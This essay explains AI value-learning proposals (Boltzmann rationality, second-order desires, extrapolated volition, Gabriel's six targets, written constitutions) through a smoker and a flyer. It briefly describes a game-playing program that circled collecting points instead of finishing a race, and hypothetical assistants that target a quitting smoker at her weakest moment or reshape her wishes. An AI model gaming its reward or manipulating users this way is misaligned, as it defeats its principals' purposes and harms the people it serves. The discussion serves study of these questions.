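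Greater capability helps less with errors that can be checked only against human opinion. If the people who rate a model's answers all think that the flyer is a hypocrite, a model that predicts their ratings better will repeat their mistake more reliably. Greater capability also doesn't settle whether to infer what the smoker wants from what she says or from the fact that she smokes, when she is the only source of evidence. Developers decide that, knowingly or not, when they choose what to reward.

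A system with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it gets better at understanding people. A program rewarded for cigarette sales would send everyone the same advert if it understood little about them, but with a better understanding it would message a smoker who is trying to quit on the evening she is most likely to relapse.

Rare mistakes can also matter more in a system that is usually right, because people give it more to do and check it less. A country would never let a program that misjudged one smoker in three run its stop-smoking service, but it might accept one that misjudged one in a thousand. If the country had six million smokers, that program would be wrong about 6,000 of them. The smokers themselves might not catch the mistakes. When Ellis and Huang let participants choose which of the two agents should decide for them, only 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference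 picked the one that predicted them better, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

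## What evidence besides conduct could show what people want?

A system that has to weigh what the smoker says against the fact that she smokes could look for more evidence. She may have put the ashtrays in the attic, she may have opinions about her cravings, and she might want something different if she knew the state of her lungs. Using any of this evidence requires a further assumption, because the proof that behaviour alone can't determine a person's goals also applies to speech. Researchers have proposed several ways of using the evidence, which differ in what they assume and who chooses the assumption.

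### Adding up different kinds of evidence

People leave traces of what they want in their surroundings. A neat row of shoes by the front door suggests that someone likes a tidy hall, because someone must have lined them up. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a single method for interpreting such traces along with choices, corrections, instructions and words. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options.

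A robot learning from a person has to know what the person could have done instead, and how each option would affect its own behaviour. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on with its plan, so the robot should infer that its plan was worse than stopping. The same reasoning discourages taking orders too literally. A robot could obey the order "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but anyone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

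The flyer's ticket and his vote for a carbon tax don't conflict once the learner accounts for the different options he had in each case. But a learner that assumed he could have halted climate change by staying at home would infer that he didn't care about it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may guess the options wrongly when nobody has stated them.

The learner can combine several pieces of evidence by assuming Boltzmann rationality for each, with a separate β for its reliability, and multiplying the probabilities. Suppose that giving up is either 1 unit of reward better for the smoker or 1 unit worse. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds of the possibility it supports by exp(β). She writes "please don't buy me cigarettes" once, with a β of 5, and smokes on 30 evenings.

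| β for each cigarette | Weight of 30 cigarettes | Weight of the note | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 trillion to 1 | 148 to 1 | She almost certainly wants to smoke |
| 0.1 | 20 to 1 | 148 to 1 | She wants to stop, at odds of about 7 to 1 |

Even with the lower β, the cigarettes would outweigh the note after 50 evenings. The formula treats each piece of evidence as independent given her goals, but her cigarettes all come from one addiction, so the thirtieth adds very little evidence beyond the first. The designers choose both the independence assumption and the values of β, and those choices largely determine the answer. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

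They also suggest that a robot could learn from *how* someone chooses to give feedback. A person who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it, which suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough. Similarly, if the smoker gives her neighbour the key to the cigarette drawer, she has passed over the easier option of telling her assistant that she wants to stop, perhaps because she has already tried that.

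### Wanting to want something else

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about what people want to want. A craving for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and a wish to be rid of the craving, or not to act on it, is a second-order desire. Frankfurt imagined three addicts who crave the same drug equally strongly. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The "wanton" addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

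People who all take the same drug every day would probably respond differently to a doctor who offered a pill that removed the craving. An assistant would learn more about what a smoker wants from whether the smoker would take such a pill than from watching another month of smoking. Armstrong's proposal to count something as a bias only if the person regards it as one relies on the same idea.

The designers make the normative assumption that the desires a person sides with represent her better than the ones she disowns, and the smoker shows which desires those are. Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that a person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as she might not care which of her first-order desires does. A second-order desire can also be worse than the first-order desire it opposes. Huckleberry Finn thinks his sympathy for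 Jim is a moral failing, so an assistant that served his second-order desires might help him overcome that sympathy.

The flyer may be glad both that he loves his mother and that he worries about the climate. If so, an assistant can't learn from his second-order desires which should take priority when he plans a trip.

### What people would want if they knew more

Some conflicts might disappear if people were better informed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree and hold back where they conflict.

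The smoker would probably want to stop under these conditions, since she would know what the cigarettes were doing to her and would have the self-control she wishes for. The flyer is harder to predict. He might fly less if he learned exactly how much harm his emissions do, but more if he learned that his mother had a year to live. He should presumably learn both, but his decision could depend on the order in which he learned them and on when he stopped learning and made up his mind.

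Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that a machine should treat a person the way an improved version of that person would want. The designers would have to decide what counts as an improvement, and nobody could check the result by asking the improved person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says it is far from clear how anyone could put such an abstract principle into practice.

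Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) stays closer to people as they are. It starts from "partial preferences", the comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in only a few ways. At breakfast, the smoker imagines climbing the stairs with and without a cough. In the evening, she imagines the next hour with and without a cigarette. The system would collect many such comparisons, partly by asking her short hypothetical questions that she could answer without being led through a long argument, and combine them into one utility function. Her meta-preferences would help set the weights, so the evening comparisons would count for less if she wanted them to.

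The agenda assumes that when someone's mental model marks one situation as better, this expresses a preference. Its designers would also have to supply rules for cases where the person's meta-preferences conflict or don't settle the matter. That gives the designers a good deal of power over the flyer. He has clear feelings about dinner with his mother and about flooded coasts, but he may never have considered how much flooding a dinner is worth. If he hasn't, the designers' rules will determine the answer.

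### Six possible targets

These proposals differ on what the evidence is supposed to show. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system could aim at and finds a problem with each.

| Target | With the smoker | With the flyer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Buy cigarettes when she says so | Book exactly the flight he types in | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose |
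| Expressed intentions | Buy the brand she meant | Correct the date if he has mistyped his mother's birthday | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Keep her supplied | Find him more flights | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Do what she would want if she knew the risks and reasoned well | Do what he would want if he knew the effects of his flights | An informed person can still want to harm herself or others |
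| Interests | Help her to stop | Protect his health and his ties to his family | What is good for one person can wrong another |
| Values | Do what is right, which may include letting her decide | Count the harm to people not yet born | Someone has to choose the moral principles |

Gabriel's example of literal obedience is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers had told it to maximise its score, so it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

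He also objects to revealed preferences for reasons beyond those that apply to the smoker. People's choices reveal little about what they want in rare situations, such as emergencies, though these may matter most. People who have had few opportunities may also ask for little because they have learned to expect little, and a system that served their preferences would help keep their opportunities limited. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient.

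Gabriel prefers values because principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system could follow the smoker's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. He defines values broadly, as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, though he thinks that in practice a system would have to follow people's beliefs about those facts. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds this definition too vague to use. It defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, except those that are only a means to something else. An assistant could then ask the smoker about a choice she made according to her values, and what she paid attention to when making it.

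That still leaves the question of whose values count when people disagree. Gabriel thinks that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory couldn't convince everybody else, so he looks for fair ways to choose principles. One is to find principles that people already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Someone who might turn out to be the flyer or a farmer on a flooding coast would probably pay attention to emissions. A third is to have people vote or deliberate.

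Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But interpretations of the principles differed between documents, companies produced more of the documents than any other type of source, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They think people's preferences come from their reasons and values, and they describe how a decision might come about in three steps. The flyer evaluates a trip separately as a kindness to his mother, as a source of emissions and as an expense, then tries to weigh these evaluations against one another, and finally decides. A utility function records only the combined result and omits his reasons. An assistant would need those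 reasons to work out what he would want if, say, his mother moved to Paris.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. Developers already do something like this when they ask people to rate a language model's answers, since the raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that developers misdescribe the method by calling it alignment with human preferences.

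The relevant standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, leaves those values room to change, and doesn't manipulate them. If a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

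Such an assistant would serve the flyer well by telling him about the train and then booking whatever he chose. Whether an assistant should order the smoker's cigarettes depends on its role. A stop-smoking coach should refuse, while a grocery service probably should not. The decision is harder for a general assistant when she asks for a packet on Monday evening, because refusing may fit her values while agreeing may respect her autonomy. The ideal includes both considerations but doesn't rank them.

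Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single ranking of all outcomes. Where people can't agree, a system could follow norms they *would* accept, or each group could run its own system, if this did little harm to anyone else. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when the harm to others is large. Aviation is such a case, because the people who book flights don't bear most of the damage.

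*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim but objects to negotiation as the remedy. Preferences can be coherent and legitimate in their own setting yet still make a society function badly. If the negotiators have bad values, the negotiation may endorse them. For example, if airlines, tourist boards and frequent flyers drew up the rules for travel assistants, they could sincerely agree that the assistants should never mention emissions, a rule that would suit them all.

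*Position* proposes a non-negotiable minimum for every system, with room for different values above it, and acknowledges that this would rule out many of people's actual preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the negotiation I have just described is unfair, because the farmer on the flooding coast wasn't there and some accounts of fairness require that no one affected has reasonable grounds to object. But that answer builds a moral minimum into the definition of a fair negotiation, so the two views are closer than they seem, since both need someone to set the minimum before the negotiation begins.

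### Principles in writing

Developers have begun to write such standards down. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to consider a user's deeper aims and long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Under the constitution, reliance on the model is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Frankfurt's test. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on authority. Its chain of command places OpenAI's rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above the user's. It also tells the models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well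 as its wording.

The company chooses the normative assumptions in these documents, although some researchers have experimented with collecting principles from the public. Written principles have an advantage over a β hidden in a program, because the smoker can read them and object. But a word like "wellbeing" doesn't settle whether the model should order her cigarettes. The model learns how to apply the word from examples and ratings, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that training on human ratings treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. A developer could publish a principle favouring people's long-term goals and still train a model that gives them whatever they rate highly in the moment.

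### Is there a goal underneath?

Many of these proposals assume that the person has a settled goal, even if her conduct hides it. She may not have one, and then better evidence wouldn't reveal it.

Economists face the same problem when they try to judge which policies are good for people who choose inconsistently. A common approach is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this "preference purification" and argue, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), that it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

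A woman in a canteen takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. She knows what is in both, has made no resolution about either and never regrets her lunch. Position may be what decides her choice, and without it she might have no preference. An economist who says that position shouldn't matter, and tries to work out what she would choose if it didn't, may then be looking for a preference she doesn't have. Insisting that she "really" wants the fruit assumes that some inner self has already decided.

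Lukas Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without the inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural conception, purified preferences can be a standard of coherence that we apply to the person from outside. This makes purification less mysterious, but there is often more than one way to become coherent. The smoker could bring her attitudes into line by giving up cigarettes or by ceasing to mind that she smokes. Even if she ought to be consistent, it doesn't follow that she ought to choose one of these over the other.

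Experiments suggest that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of gambles like these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | +$3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | +$3.94 |

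In a 1971 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of gambles, each with a safe gamble that offered a good chance of a small prize and a long shot at a larger one. They asked people to choose between the two and, separately, to put a price on each. In one experiment, nearly three-quarters of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize. An AI that learned only from these participants' choices in those pairs would therefore infer the opposite preference from one that learned only from their prices.

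Some people may have no ranking of their options to report. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference can't explain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the same work as evidence that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, meaning that a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. Their example is someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom.

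If people's answers depend partly on how they are asked, a machine that asks them what they want helps to create the preferences it records. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, nobody can tell a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want. By that standard, a shopping assistant that gradually taught the smoker to stop worrying about her health would count as a success, because she would be satisfied.

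The objection doesn't show that people have no goals. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles were worth almost the same on average. Nearly everyone would prefer winning $16 to losing $2, and the smoker doesn't want lung cancer, however the questions are worded. But she may not have a settled view of how much risk a cigarette is worth. The flyer's preferences may be even less settled, since he has probably never had to decide how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a visit to his mother is worth.

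### Helping someone who hasn't decided

A system could first check whether a preference is stable. It could ask the smoker what she wants on Sunday morning and again on Monday evening, framing the question in terms of money and then health. Consistent answers would be fairly good evidence of a goal. If her answers differ, the system shouldn't average them and treat the result as her true wish, because the average may not match any view she holds.

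The system can still help in ways that make sense on any plausible account of what she wants. She would presumably like to know about a treatment that works, whether or not she decides to use it. The system can also help her decide, for example by offering to lock the drawer on terms she sets, including how she can undo them. If she then resolves to stop, her resolution may partly create that goal rather than reflect one she already had. That seems acceptable if she knew the facts and the system hadn't been steering her towards it.

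The system can't be perfectly neutral, because it has to present the options in some order and needs a default if she never answers. Leaving things as they are isn't neutral either, because addiction may make it harder for her to choose later. Designers can reasonably prefer defaults that are easy to reverse and tell people what those defaults are, but they are still choosing for her.

The flyer can decide for himself how much a visit is worth. His assistant can show him the train and the emissions, then book what he picks. But the damage to the farmer's fields is no less definite because the flyer is unsure of his priorities, and what the flyer wants doesn't determine how much damage the farmer should have to put up with. A carbon tax, which the flyer already votes for, would partly answer that question.
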